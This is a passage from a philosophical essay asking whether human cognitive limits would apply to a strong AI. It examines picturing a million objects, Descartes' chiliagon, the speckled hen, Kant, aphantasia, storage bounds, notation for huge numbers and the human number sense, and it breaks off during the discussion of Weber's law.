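# Would Human Cognitive Limits Apply to a Strong AI?

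## What could make a mental limit fixed

Human cognitive limits are bounds on what people can perceive, hold in mind, imagine and understand. Psychologists have measured some, such as how many items a person can take in at a glance, and philosophers have argued about whether there are truths no human could ever grasp. Work on artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a machine as intelligent as a person would have the same limits.

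Nobody can picture a million objects. A person can picture three apples on a table, and perhaps a crowd in a stadium, but the imagined crowd does not contain a million separate people whose heads could be counted. If this limit comes from the brain's material, a finite number of rather slow cells that evolved for other purposes, then a machine without a brain may be able to picture the million with ease. But the limit might come instead from the way the brain organises its work, or from a difficulty that anything trying to picture a million things would face.

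### Two senses of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" for a claim about minds. According to strong AI, as Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined it, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and its program explains how human cognition works. Weak AI is the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle had no quarrel with weak AI. Against the strong claim he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching some Chinese symbols to others. He gets so good at following the rules that his written answers to questions about Chinese stories look exactly like a native speaker's, and he still understands none of it. So, he argued, running a program is never enough for understanding. (He did not deny that machines could think.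 He thought that brains are machines, and that any other thinking machine would need causal powers equal to a brain's.)

More commonly, "strong AI" means a machine that can do the full range of things people can do. Definitions of superintelligence are usually based on ability too, but require more than human-level general intelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that such a definition doesn't specify how to build the machine or whether it would have subjective experience. From here on, "strong AI" means a machine with general intelligence at least equal to a human's, whether or not it has subjective experience.

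Searle assumes that the Chinese room answers perfectly, so his argument, even if sound, puts no limit on what a programmed machine could do. It concerns whether anyone inside is picturing anything. Whether a machine could hold a million separately located objects and answer questions about any one of them is a question about ability, so we can study it without deciding whether the machine would experience a vast inner scene.

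### Material, organisation and task

A limit on what a mind can do might come from its substrate, the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. It might come from its functional architecture, meaning its basic operations, memory stores and codes, described without reference to their material. It might also come from the task, or from the world in which the mind has to carry it out, if either demands something that no finite reasoner can supply.

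The vision scientist David Marr argued in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that a system that processes information needs to be described at four loosely related levels: the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, and the hardware. His example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics is the same however the transform is calculated. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, the Fast Fourier Transform, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will do it optically, all at once. The problem determines what to compute, the hardware largely determines which mechanisms are available, and the choice of algorithm depends on both.

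Marr complained that people who try to connect perception with physiology often mistake the level at which a phenomenon arises. After-images, the ghostly patches that linger after a bright light, are mainly a matter of biophysics. The Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one looks at it, is mainly a matter of information processing. A mental limit invites the same mistake. (Later writers usually count three levels, and McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, thought the threefold scheme promising but misleading. The argument here doesn't depend on the count.)

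A pocket calculator, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn uses as an example in *What is Cognitive Science?*, illustrates functional architecture well. If the printing is faint, Pylyshyn looks for an electrical or mechanical cause. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than that of a small one, its method of calculation explains the difference. If the last digit of an answer is off by one, the explanation is the size of the calculator's storage registers. Pylyshyn notes that this size is not a physical property, because the same explanation would hold for calculators that were physically quite different. A ten-digit register drops the eleventh digit whether it is built from gears or chips. An architectural limit on a mind would likewise apply to any mind with the same architecture, whatever it was made of.

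Pylyshyn used the example of a mysterious box to show how a pattern in behaviour can be mistaken for a fact about how a system is built. The box emits single and double electrical spikes. The single spike nearly always follows the double one, except after one particular pattern, when the order flips. This happens because the box transmits English words in Morse code, and their spelling follows the rule "i before e except after c". If it transmitted German instead, the pattern would disappear even though the wiring was unchanged. People may likewise fail at something their minds have the capacity to do because of what they believe or how they habitually approach it. Pylyshyn had proposed in *Computation and cognition* (1980) that a function belongs to the fixed architecture only if goals, beliefs, inferences and unspoken knowledge cannot influence it. So before asking whether a limit comes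 from neurons or from organisation, researchers should check that it doesn't go away when the person learns something or tries another approach.

Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same architecture could exist in a different material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, against theorists who held that every mental kind is identical to some neural kind. He argued that a single psychological kind, such as pain, could occur in many distinct physical kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* judges that memory is probably multiply realisable and that water is not. It also records an early objection that if all cases of memory resemble one another, they may share some physical property.

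Strong computationalism is a more ambitious doctrine, which holds that the mind is a computational system and that cognition is computation. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) explains that substrate independence follows from this view, much as the same software can run on different hardware. But we can study limits without accepting strong computationalism, provided the capacity being studied can exist in more than one material, as digit storage does in brains and calculators.

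### The swap test

This suggests testing any given limit by changing the material while keeping the architecture, then changing the architecture while keeping the material, and checking each time whether the limit remains.

If a limit disappears when only the material changes, the material caused it. If it survives the new material but disappears with a new architecture, the architecture caused it. If it survives every change, it probably belongs to the task or the world, though perhaps nobody has yet tried the right architecture. The causes can also be mixed, as Marr's remark about hardware and mechanisms should lead us to expect. Neurons may make some architectures easy to implement and rule out others. The limit would then come directly from the architecture and indirectly from the material, and a machine would have it only if its designers copied that architecture or training happened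 to produce it.

Most people who hear a string of random digits read aloud at a steady pace can repeat only a handful in order. Almost no one can repeat thirty without special training.

If every neuron were replaced by an electronic part that did the same job at the same speed, the new system would store as much as the old one and lose it as quickly, so it would start to fail at the same length of string. This is nearly true by definition, since the swap preserves whatever does the storing, but it shows that switching to silicon would not by itself remove the limit. Anyone who disagrees has to name a property of neurons that affects memory span and that the functional description leaves out.

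Speed is the obvious candidate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a memory trace fades after 2 seconds unless the mind refreshes it, and that each refresh takes 0.3 seconds. Then the mind can keep six digits alive, because 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7. Now run the same system a thousand times faster. Traces fade after 2 milliseconds, a refresh takes 0.3 milliseconds, and the answer is still six. The span depends on a ratio, and a material that speeds up both processes equally leaves the ratio alone. A material that sped up only the refreshing would lengthen the span. (Whether human working memory, the small store that holds information in use for seconds, really works this way is a separate and disputed matter.)

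Another way to find the source of a limit is to keep the material the same and change the architecture. Nobody can give a person a larger memory store made of the same neurons, but engineers do the equivalent when they build a wider register from the same kind of chip, and this raises the limit. An ordinary laptop can repeat a million digits without error, but it differs from a person in both material and organisation, so its success doesn't show which difference matters. An artificial network that failed on the same tasks as people would be more informative, because it would have the human limit without the neurons.

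The digit-span task itself also contributes to the limit. Random digits have no pattern to exploit, so there is no general way to compress them. Each digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so a string of a thousand needs about 3,320 bits. A memory of 3,000 bits has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or roughly 10⁹⁰³, which is too few to give each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings its own state. Every finite memory therefore has a limited digit span, whatever its material or design. On the reasoning so far, whether that span is a handful of digits or a billion seems to depend mainly on the architecture, not the task.

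### Hard and soft limits

A mental limit is hard if no effort or aid can overcome it, and soft if more time, training or tools can. Soft limits matter less than they seem to. Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat from memory, is soft because anyone with a pencil can write down a thousand digits and read them back.

The pencil is an example of scaffolding, which covers all the external aids to thought: notation, diagrams, instruments and other people. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) argues that much pessimism about human understanding comes from considering a single unaided brain. It criticises philosophers who believe in cognitive closure, the idea that a mind's make-up can permanently prevent it from grasping a given idea or truth. The naked eye cannot detect ultraviolet light, but instruments can make it visible. No scientist could model the climate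 in their head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community collectively does. The paper uses "soft" a little differently, for a limit at which progress gets ever harder but never definitely stops. It compares this to getting bogged down in a swamp rather than hitting a wall.

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish two things that an aid might provide, representational access and imaginative access. Mathematicians have representational access to a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, because they can describe it and work out how many faces, edges and vertices it has. It is doubtful that any of them have imaginative access, which would mean picturing a tesseract as everyone can picture a cube. A million objects are similar. Anybody who has learned the notation can write 1,000,000, halve it, or say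 which number comes just before it, and none of this requires or produces a picture of a million objects. So the limit on reasoning about a million is very soft, but this is no evidence that the limit on picturing a million is soft too.

Scaffolding complicates comparisons between humans and machines. Comparing an unaided human with a computer that has a large disk may be like comparing a person without a notebook to a person with one. The disk could count as part of the machine's mind or as an aid to it, and the size of the machine's "own" memory depends on which we choose. I see no deep fact that settles where to draw the line between mind and aid, but a comparison should at least draw it in the same place for humans and machines.

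### The charge of computational dualism

A more radical doubt is whether a mind can be separated from what it runs on. Bennett (2024) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the concept of intelligent software is flawed, because the hardware that interprets software determines what the software does. If he is right, it's unclear what the swap test holds constant.

Bennett's argument starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that some theorists took for an upper bound on intelligence. AIXI predicts the future by favouring the shortest programs that fit the past, a formal version of Ockham's razor, and chooses its actions accordingly. How short a program is depends on the universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that interprets it. Bennett grants that the choice of machine hardly matters for passive prediction, since switching machines changes the number of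 errors only by a constant. A passive predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so it can recover from a bad start. But when an agent acts, its choices affect what it sees, and a bad starting assumption can steer it away from the evidence that would correct it. The computer scientists Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that AIXI is optimal only relative to a chosen interpreter.

Bennett generalises the point with three functions: f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the system pursues its goals. Performance depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about how well f₁ performs by itself has no objective content. Bennett calls the practice of treating such claims as objective "computational dualism", because it repeats Descartes's idea that an immaterial mind steers the body through the pineal gland.

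Much of the distinction between substrate and architecture still holds despite this objection. The objection would defeat the distinction if "architecture" meant f₁, the program text, because the same text can behave quite differently under a different interpreter. But a register size, or the rate at which a store loses its contents, is a property of the running system, f₂(f₁), described without reference to its material, so two physically different machines can share it. *Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture* (Worrall, 2000) quotes a related point from Pylyshyn, that there is no principled difference between a "virtual" architecture, which one machine simulates in software, and a "real" one, since both are physical. Bennett's own alternative does not tie intelligence to a particular material either. He describes systems by their inputs and outputs, and he likens the policies that connect the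 two to functionalist explanations of the human mind.

Bennett argues that every system works within a finite vocabulary of states that its physical embodiment can realise, and that this vocabulary limits its intelligence. If so, we can't judge a mind's limits in the abstract, for instance by claiming that a strong AI could picture any number of objects because software has no size. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The general point about finite vocabularies seems right. The conclusion is harder to assess because it rests on his own definitions and treats all tasks as equally likely. He also gives no figure for any actual machine, so a machine's limit could still be a billion times higher than a human's.

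The objection also shows that the swap test must hold the world fixed, including the pace at which things happen in it. If someone reads out digits at one per second, a human-speed memory refreshes about three times between digits, while the imaginary memory that runs a thousand times faster has to refresh over 3,000 times. If one refresh in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of an error in each gap is about 0.03% for the human-speed memory and 28% for the fast one. The fast memory would probably repeat fewer digits than the person, even though it has the same architecture and a much faster material.

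## Picturing, sensing and naming a large number

Someone who tries to visualise a million might want an image of exactly a million items, a feel for how much a million is, or only a symbol to reason with, such as 1,000,000. A feel for the amount includes knowing that a million grains of rice is about a sackful, not a shipload. People have the symbol and some of the feel, but lack the image. Since people can have one of these abilities without another, a machine could improve on one without improving on the others.

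### The thousand-sided figure

Descartes separated the image from the symbol in the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He understood what a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand sides, is as easily as he understood a triangle. He could also see the triangle's three lines in his mind's eye, but not the chiliagon's thousand. When he thought of a chiliagon, he pictured a vague figure, but he would have pictured the same one for a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides. The figure was therefore not an image of a chiliagon, and it did not help him work out how a chiliagon differs from other polygons. He could both understand and picture a pentagon, although picturing it took a special effort.

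The remark about the myriagon, a polygon with ten thousand sides, is the best part of this. A picture shows a thousand sides rather than ten thousand only if something in the picture would change if the number did. Anyone can apply this test without asking how vivid the picture seems.

The example does mix up number with fineness of detail. A regular chiliagon 20 cm across is never more than half a thousandth of a millimetre from the circle through its corners (own calculation). No eye could tell the two apart, so it isn't surprising that people can't tell them apart in imagination. How hard the figure is to picture depends heavily on the format of the picture. A computer that stored it as a grid of black and white dots would need a grid about 405,000 dots across, or about 20 GB, for the gap to be one dot wide. A myriagon would take 10,000 times as much. But a list of the chiliagon's corners,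 at 8 bytes per corner, takes only 8 kB and records every side.

Descartes thought he could lose the power of imagining and still be the same mind, so he concluded that imagining probably depends on a body. In present terms, he attributed the limit to the substrate. But his observations don't favour that explanation, because a mind with a small store for images would notice the same things whatever the store was made of.

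### How many speckles?

Someone who glances at a speckled hen in good light can see the speckles clearly but can't say how many there are. Roderick Chisholm discussed the case in *The Problem of the Speckled Hen* (1942). In a passage that Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes, he wrote that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice", and denied that the trouble lies in speckles we fail to notice.

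Now suppose a person only imagines the hen. They would say that it has many speckles but could not say how many. *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens* (Fantl and Howell, 2003) sets out four possible answers to whether the image has a definite number of speckles. The first is that there is no image, because an image would need a definite number of speckles and the person would know that number. The second, which Fantl and Howell call introspective fallibilism, is that there is a definite number but people can be wrong about their own images. The third is that the image is indeterminate, with many speckles but no particular number of them. The fourth is that the image keeps changing, so a person who counts the speckles finishes with a different hen from the one they started with.

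Fantl and Howell favour fallibilism. They point out that people can count well or badly, and that nobody would need to count if they already knew everything about their image. Appealing to a changing image doesn't help, because one can still ask about the image the person had when they began to count. Either it had a number of speckles that the person didn't know, which is fallibilism again, or it had no definite number, which makes it indeterminate. Fantl and Howell doubt that indeterminate images make sense. Besides, the image seems to be of a hen with a definite number of speckles. If it only seems so, people are wrong about their own images, which is the conclusion that calling the image indeterminate was meant to avoid.

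This last argument is too quick, because we can say that a hen has a definite number of speckles without saying which number. An image could likewise present a hen as having a definite number of speckles without presenting it as having any particular number. Computers provide examples of indeterminate images. A grid of coloured dots fixes the number of speckles on a hen, whether or not anyone counts them, but a program can instead store an outline and a texture, such as dark spots of roughly a certain size and density. The texture record is much richer than the word "speckled", and a program could draw any number of different hens from it, but it has no particular number of speckles.

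Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, argues that the puzzle depends on a mistaken "pictorialist" assumption, that people see general properties only by way of specific ones. On that assumption, a person must see individual speckles before seeing that the hen has many. Munton thinks vision often starts from uncertainty and picks up the general property without first picking up the specific ones. If that is true of seeing, it is probably even more true of imagining, because an imagined hen has only what the imaginer has put into it, while a real hen has speckles that someone can go back and count.

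So an image can have many speckles without having a definite number of them if its format is like the texture record rather than the grid of dots. Experiments would have to determine which format human imagery uses, and introspection seems to be a poor guide. The texture format would produce an image like the imagined stadium crowd, which has no countable heads.

### Kant on taking in parts and grasping a whole

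Section 26 of Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) explains why we can't picture a million people by adding them to an imagined crowd one by one. Kant wrote that the imagination takes in parts one after another, which he called apprehension, and holds them together in a single view, which he called comprehension. Apprehension can go on for ever, but comprehension soon reaches a maximum because the earlier parts begin to fade as the imagination moves on to later ones, until it loses as much as it gains. He illustrated this with a traveller's remark that the pyramids make their full impression only from the right distance. From too far away, the tiers of stone blur, and from too close, the eye takes so long to move from the base to the top that the viewer has partly lost the lowest tiers by then.

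Kant's account could describe a memory with a fixed number of slots. After receiving a million items, such a memory would contain only the last few. Nothing in the account depends on nerves, and Kant gives no reason why the maximum should come at any particular point. Any finite store has a maximum, as the digit-span example showed, and that maximum depends largely on the store's design.

Kant saw that a number concept can hold together "logically" what no image can. Arithmetic works equally well whether people group units in tens or in fours, and whether the unit is a foot or the diameter of the earth, which nobody can take in at a glance. But he also thought that a symbol can stand for a definite magnitude only if people grasp at least one magnitude directly. If a mile is defined as a number of feet, someone still has to know how long a foot is, and defining the foot by another number only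 postpones the problem.

His examples also show how people extend that feel by grasping one manageable ratio at a time. The height of a man gives a measure for a tree, the tree for a mountain, the mountain for the earth, the earth for the planetary system, and that system for the Milky Way. The same method works with time. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, and a billion seconds is nearly 32 years (own calculation). Nobody can picture a billion of anything afterwards, but many people find that a billion now feels much larger than a million.

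A machine's direct grasp of a size might be a sensor reading or the tick of an internal clock. Kant probably would not have accepted these, since he ties the direct grasp to sensory intuition. But a weaker version of his claim seems safe: a system that could manipulate numerals perfectly but link none of them to anything it could detect or do would have no feel for magnitude.

Does the feel for magnitude depend on holding an image? Dell’Acqua, Sessa and colleagues (2024), in *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory*, measured how much people could hold in visual working memory, and also how well they could compare groups of dots without counting. They found no correlation. If people judged number by inspecting a stored image, those with larger stores should have judged better. A missing correlation is fairly weak evidence, because noisy tests can hide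 a real one, but it does point towards two separate abilities. (How precise the human sense of number is, and why, is a subject in itself.)

### Number work without images

People can reason about a million without picturing a million objects, but they might still need some image, perhaps of a few sample objects or of digits on a page. David Hume believed that all abstract thought needs an image. On his theory, a person must first picture a particular triangle to think about triangles in general.

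Researchers can test this by studying people with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* (2024) found it in 0.9% of a pooled sample of 9,063 people, while *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) gives a range of 2% to 5%. Variation in imagery has been known since the nineteenth century, when Francis Galton remarked that scientists "as a class have feeble powers of visual representation".

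The philosophers Uku Tooming and Roomet Jakapi argue that aphantasia refutes Hume's view that abstract thought requires images. According to Research in Estonia's *Aphantasia challenges a centuries-old theory of abstract thought* (2026), they reason that if Hume were right, people with aphantasia would struggle with geometry, morality and mathematics, which they don't. A defender of Hume could reply that such people imagine sounds or touch instead, but some have no sensory imagery of any kind. They may still have a schematic sense of where things are, but Tooming and Jakapi think this is too thin to count as the sensory image Hume required. They may also think in words, but Hume needed images to explain how anyone understands abstract words. Tooming and Jakapi think a better reply is that people with aphantasia have unconscious images, but they reject this too, citing a lack of evidence.

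The unconscious-image reply probably deserves more weight than that. People who deny having images do about as well as others on many tasks that seem to need them, a long-standing puzzle. Phillips's *Aphantasia reimagined* lists the current explanations: these people may describe ordinary experiences in unusual words, be bad at introspection, have unconscious images, or have no images and use other strategies. Takamura, Coustaty and colleagues (2026), in *Similar eye movements in aphantasia and visualizers during mental map exploration*, found that people with aphantasia tended to look towards the imagined places on a map just as others did. This may mean that they have images with reduced access to them, or that their non-visual strategies work very well. *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, by Purkart, Delem and colleagues, notes that most studies rely on what people report,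 which leaves open whether images can exist without reaching consciousness. So aphantasia is good evidence that abstract thought can do without conscious images, but much weaker evidence that it can do without any image-like code.

In *Aphantasia and Mathematical Thinking*, Sims (2018) describes his own experience as a research mathematician who has never been able to call up a mental picture. He thinks of himself as broadly a geometer, and compares his imagination to a completely dark room that someone has accurately described to him. He knows what is in it and where, and he could reach out and touch things. He suspects that freedom from visual detail helps him think abstractly. He finds it hard to do long algebra in his head, because without pen and paper he cannot look back at an earlier step unless he has made an effort to memorise it. This is one man's account, and nobody appears to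 have published a controlled test of arithmetic in people with aphantasia.

*Abacus in the Brain* describes a comparable case, a skilled abacus user who had once been able to picture an abacus easily. Two months after a stroke in the right half of her brain, she noticed during a digit span test that she could no longer picture it. She could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, and she got every arithmetic problem right in a standard test for language loss, though such a test is unlikely to be hard for an expert.

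Both cases suggest that when images help with numbers, they do so by holding symbols and partial results, as scratch paper does. A modern Japanese abacus has five beads in each column, so a person can represent 1,000,000 by picturing seven columns with 35 beads in total, without picturing a million objects.

Studies of memory give this idea mixed support. Delem (2026) reports that people with aphantasia match others on a wide range of tasks, including working memory tests. But Zhao, Vogel and Bainbridge found them less accurate on average at briefly remembering colours, fractals and words, according to a summary in a specialist website's *Research library*. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes a person with aphantasia who did as well as others on a memory task until it demanded high precision. It also recounts an experiment in which people with aphantasia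 answered questions about imagined objects, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer, as accurately as others but more slowly. Perhaps images provide a useful extra store for details, but a computer has other stores and would not need images for that.

### What would count as a machine picturing something

Researchers tend to define mental imagery as a conscious experience, according to Scientific American. By that definition, a machine pictures something only if it has experiences, and its performance won't show whether it does. Even among humans, scores on imagery tasks are a poor guide to experience, since people with and without aphantasia can score similarly while reporting very different inner experiences.

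Picturing can also be defined without reference to experience. In this sense, a machine pictures a million objects if it keeps a separate record of each one when none of them is present, and can answer a question about any of them. It should also be able to move one object without disturbing the rest, and to work out facts that nobody entered, such as which two objects are closest together. Sims's dark room seems to meet this standard for a modest number of objects, without any visual experience. A texture record of a crowd does not meet it, and neither does an image file that the machine cannot use in its reasoning.

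A processor reads the records a few at a time, but the earlier ones stay in memory while it reads the later ones, and it has to take account of them all to find the closest pair. For questions of ability, that is enough comprehension, though Kant might object that it is only apprehension. Picturing with experience would also require the million objects to appear together in a single experience, as three apples can. There is no agreed test for whether this happens in a machine.

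### What the storage costs

The cheapest record of an object is one bit, enough to note whether it is red or green. N objects then cost N bits. As with the random digits, no code can do better for every possible colouring. The number itself costs far less. In positional notation each extra binary digit doubles the range, so writing N takes about log₂ N bits. A record of the rough size alone, to the nearest power of two below N, is cheaper still, because the store need only hold the exponent. These are own calculations:

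| Number of items | One bit per item | Number in binary | Rough size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ (a million) | 125 kB | 20 bits | 5 bits |
| 10¹² (a trillion) | 125 GB | 40 bits | 6 bits |
| 10⁸⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁷⁹ bytes | 266 bits | 9 bits |

A computer can store the colors of a million red and green objects in less space than a typical photograph, and the colors of a trillion on a laptop's disk. Adding each object's position, as three 4-byte coordinates, raises the totals to about 12 MB and 12 TB. Judged by storage, a machine's limit is far above the million objects that humans cannot picture.

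The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine built of atoms could use even one atom for each of 10⁸⁰ items. Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, cites a more generous physical estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for the universe, but admits that he cannot judge the argument for it. That figure covers the whole universe, and nobody could build a memory out of all of it. His simpler estimate allows about 10⁶³ operations in the lifetime of the universe, at one per Planck time (about 10⁴³ of which fit in a second), which is too few to make 10⁸⁰ marks one after another.

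A machine could cheat by numbering the items from 1 to 10⁸⁰ and using a short program that scrambles an item's number and colours the item red or green according to the result. The program could give the colour of any item, and would give the same answer next week. So it would pass part of the test for picturing, with 10⁸⁰ objects and a few kilobytes of code. It would fail on questions about the whole, such as how many items are red. That number is definite, because the program settles every colour, but with a good enough scramble there may be no practical way to find it. This is like the speckled hen as Fantl and Howell see it, with a definite number of speckles that its owner doesn't know. The program can also be this short only because it chooses the colours. If the colours had to match 10⁸⁰ real objects, with no pattern among them, it would need 10⁸⁰ bits again.

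### Names for numbers that nobody could write out

Positional notation also fails, but only for much larger numbers. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, which is too many to physically write out. Exponential notation can still name it in a few characters, as 10^(10¹⁰⁰), because it specifies how to calculate the number instead of listing its digits.

A short formula for a number can be enough to reason about it without using its digits. Kornai asks whether 10^(10¹¹ + 1) + 1 is prime. Written out, this is a 1, then a hundred billion zeros, then another 1. The best general test for primes would need about 10⁶⁶ steps, which would take over a million billion years even at one step per Planck time. But 10 is one less than 11, so any odd power of 10 is one less than some multiple of 11. The exponent here is odd, so adding 1 gives a multiple of 11, and the number is not prime. A program could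 also check this by dividing the digits by 11, since they would fit in about 42 GB. The same short proof shows that 10^(10¹⁰⁰ + 1) + 1 is not prime, although its digits could not be stored anywhere.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented a notation that goes much further. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3³), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits, which would just about fit on a 2 TB disk. The number of digits in 3↑↑5 is itself about 3.6 trillion digits long. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, four repeat the triple arrow, and so on. Graham's number, which came out of a problem in combinatorics, is the 64th number in a sequence that starts with 3↑↑↑↑3. Each later number in the sequence is written with two 3s, and the number of arrows between them equals the previous number.

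Graham's number ends in 7. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so the last digit depends only on the remainder when the exponent is divided by 4. In Graham's number the exponent is an odd power of 3, which always leaves remainder 3, so the last digit is the third in the cycle. Nobody knows the first digit. Having a name for a number lets us work out only what its definition makes easy to compute, which can be very little.

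A questioner on AskPhilosophers (2014) asked whether symbols such as π allow people to represent numbers in a way that computers, with their finite strings of bits, cannot. They don't seem to. The symbol π is also finite, and it refers to an exact number because it has a short definition. A program can store the same definition and calculate with it. Kornai notes that the record calculation of π has reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ digits and needed 1.5 million GB of storage, but the method for generating them fits on a page.

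### Why most large numbers have no short name

Arrow notation gives Graham's number a short name, but no notation can do this for every huge number, because there are more huge numbers than short names.

Take all the numbers that n bits can write, from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. There are 2ⁿ of them. A description, in any language, can itself be written as a string of bits, and it names at most one number. The strings shorter than n − c bits number

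1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Even if each of these strings named a different n-bit number, they would name only (2^(n−c) − 1) / 2ⁿ of the n-bit numbers, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a description shorter than n − c bits. With c = 10, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than its binary digits. With c = 20, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter.

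The same calculation applies to words. Kornai estimates that a person has around 10⁴ basic concepts, perhaps 10⁵. With 10⁵ words there are about 10⁵⁰ phrases of up to ten words, nearly all of them nonsense. There are 9 × 10⁵⁹ numbers with 60 digits. Whatever meanings people gave the phrases, fewer than one in nine billion of these numbers could have a name of ten words or fewer (own calculation).

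Bennett's objection that a program's length depends on what interprets it applies here, but it doesn't change the result. A new language changes which numbers get short names, but it can't create more short strings. Intelligence doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what is describing the numbers.

Pointers look like an exception. "The number on that disk" is a short phrase, and it could pick out any number that fits on a disk. Kornai makes a similar distinction for human memory, between things a person knows directly and things for which they have only an index entry. But a pointer works only while the disk exists, and the disk has to hold all the digits. For typical numbers with 10¹⁰⁰ digits there can be no such disk. (Nor is there a general procedure for proving that a given number has no short description, which is a matter of uncomputability.)

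### Where a machine would gain

The machine's advantage is greatest in picturing. People can picture only a handful of separate items at once, while a machine with an ordinary disk could picture a trillion, if picturing means only storing a representation of each. The size of its storage limits the number of items, unless they follow a pattern that a program can generate. Adding storage would not show whether the machine had any experience of a trillion things.

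Sensing how large a number is, unlike picturing it, takes little memory. Nine bits are enough to record the rough size of 10⁸⁰, so a shortage of storage does not explain why the human sense of number is coarse. A machine could be far more precise about quantities it can detect and could know many more comparisons, but it would eventually run out of things to compare. Even the number of ways to fill 10¹²⁰ bits with zeros and ones is negligible beside 3↑↑5, so nothing in the physical world would give a machine, or anyone else, a sense of how large 3↑↑5 is.

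A machine would have the least advantage over people in naming large numbers, because a person with a pencil can already write 10⁸⁰ or define Graham's number. A machine could handle much longer descriptions and work out more from them, which would matter a great deal in mathematics. But neither a person nor a machine will ever be able to single out a number that has 10¹⁰⁰ digits with no pattern in them.

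## What limits the human sense of number

People can't reliably tell at a glance whether a tray holds 20 marbles or 22, but a shortage of storage isn't the reason. The sense of number is more precise for small quantities, so hardly anyone would mistake three marbles for four.

### Exact up to about four

The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons experimented on himself and published the results in *Nature* in 1871. According to Shawcross's *Weber's Law* (2015), he threw black beans at a target 4½ inches across and judged how many had landed in it. He made no mistakes with four beans or fewer, and did worse as the number rose. Because he left the number to chance, he got 156 throws of seven beans but only 23 of three and 11 of fifteen, according to Shawcross's *Jevons'es Data* (2015). His perfect record with three therefore rests on few throws by one person, but later experimenters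 confirmed the pattern.

In 1949 the psychologist E. L. Kaufman and colleagues named this ability subitizing, from the Latin for "sudden" (Bertamini, *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*, 2023). Subitizing means seeing exactly how many items there are without counting. The time people need to answer barely rises from one item to three or four, then climbs steeply with each further item. Psychologists disagree about where the range ends. According to *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*, Kaufman and colleagues put the limit at six and a later study put it at three. Most researchers now put it at about four.

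Subitizing is so quick that many psychologists thought it happened automatically, before a person pays attention to anything. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, tested this on 14 people. Each display lasted 200 milliseconds, too short for counting, and showed a coloured diamond inside a ring of 9 to 13 striped patches. Between one and eight of the patches had high contrast, and participants had to say how many. Sometimes this was their only task. At other times they first had to answer either an easy question about the diamond (was any of it red?) or a hard one (did it have certain colours in a certain arrangement?). The pictures were the same for both questions, so only the demand on attention differed. Accuracy for one to four patches fell with the easy question and fell further with the hard one.

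So subitizing does need attention, at least when the items are mixed with others. Participants had to pick out the high-contrast patches before judging how many there were, and some of the impairment may have been in picking them out.

### Beyond four, the ratio matters

For larger groups people rely on the approximate number sense, a rough sense of quantity that needs neither words nor counting. It follows Weber's law, which says that the ease of telling two amounts apart depends on the ratio between them. In the standard model, a group of n items produces an internal signal that varies from one occasion to the next. The signals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean n and standard deviation w × n. Here w is the Weber fraction, which measures how coarse a person's number sense is. When someone compares two groups, the difference between the signals has mean n₁ −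 n₂ and standard deviation w√(n₁² + n₂²). The person answers correctly whenever this difference has the right sign, so

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. It equals 50% at zero and about 84% at one.

If w = 0.15, the fraction in the brackets for 10 against 12 is 2 / (0.15 × 15.6) ≈ 0.85, which gives about 80% correct answers. For 1,000 against 1,200, the top and bottom of the fraction are both a hundred times larger, so the share of correct answers is again about 80%. For 1,000 against 1,002, the fraction is about 0.009 and the chance of a correct answer is 50.4%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

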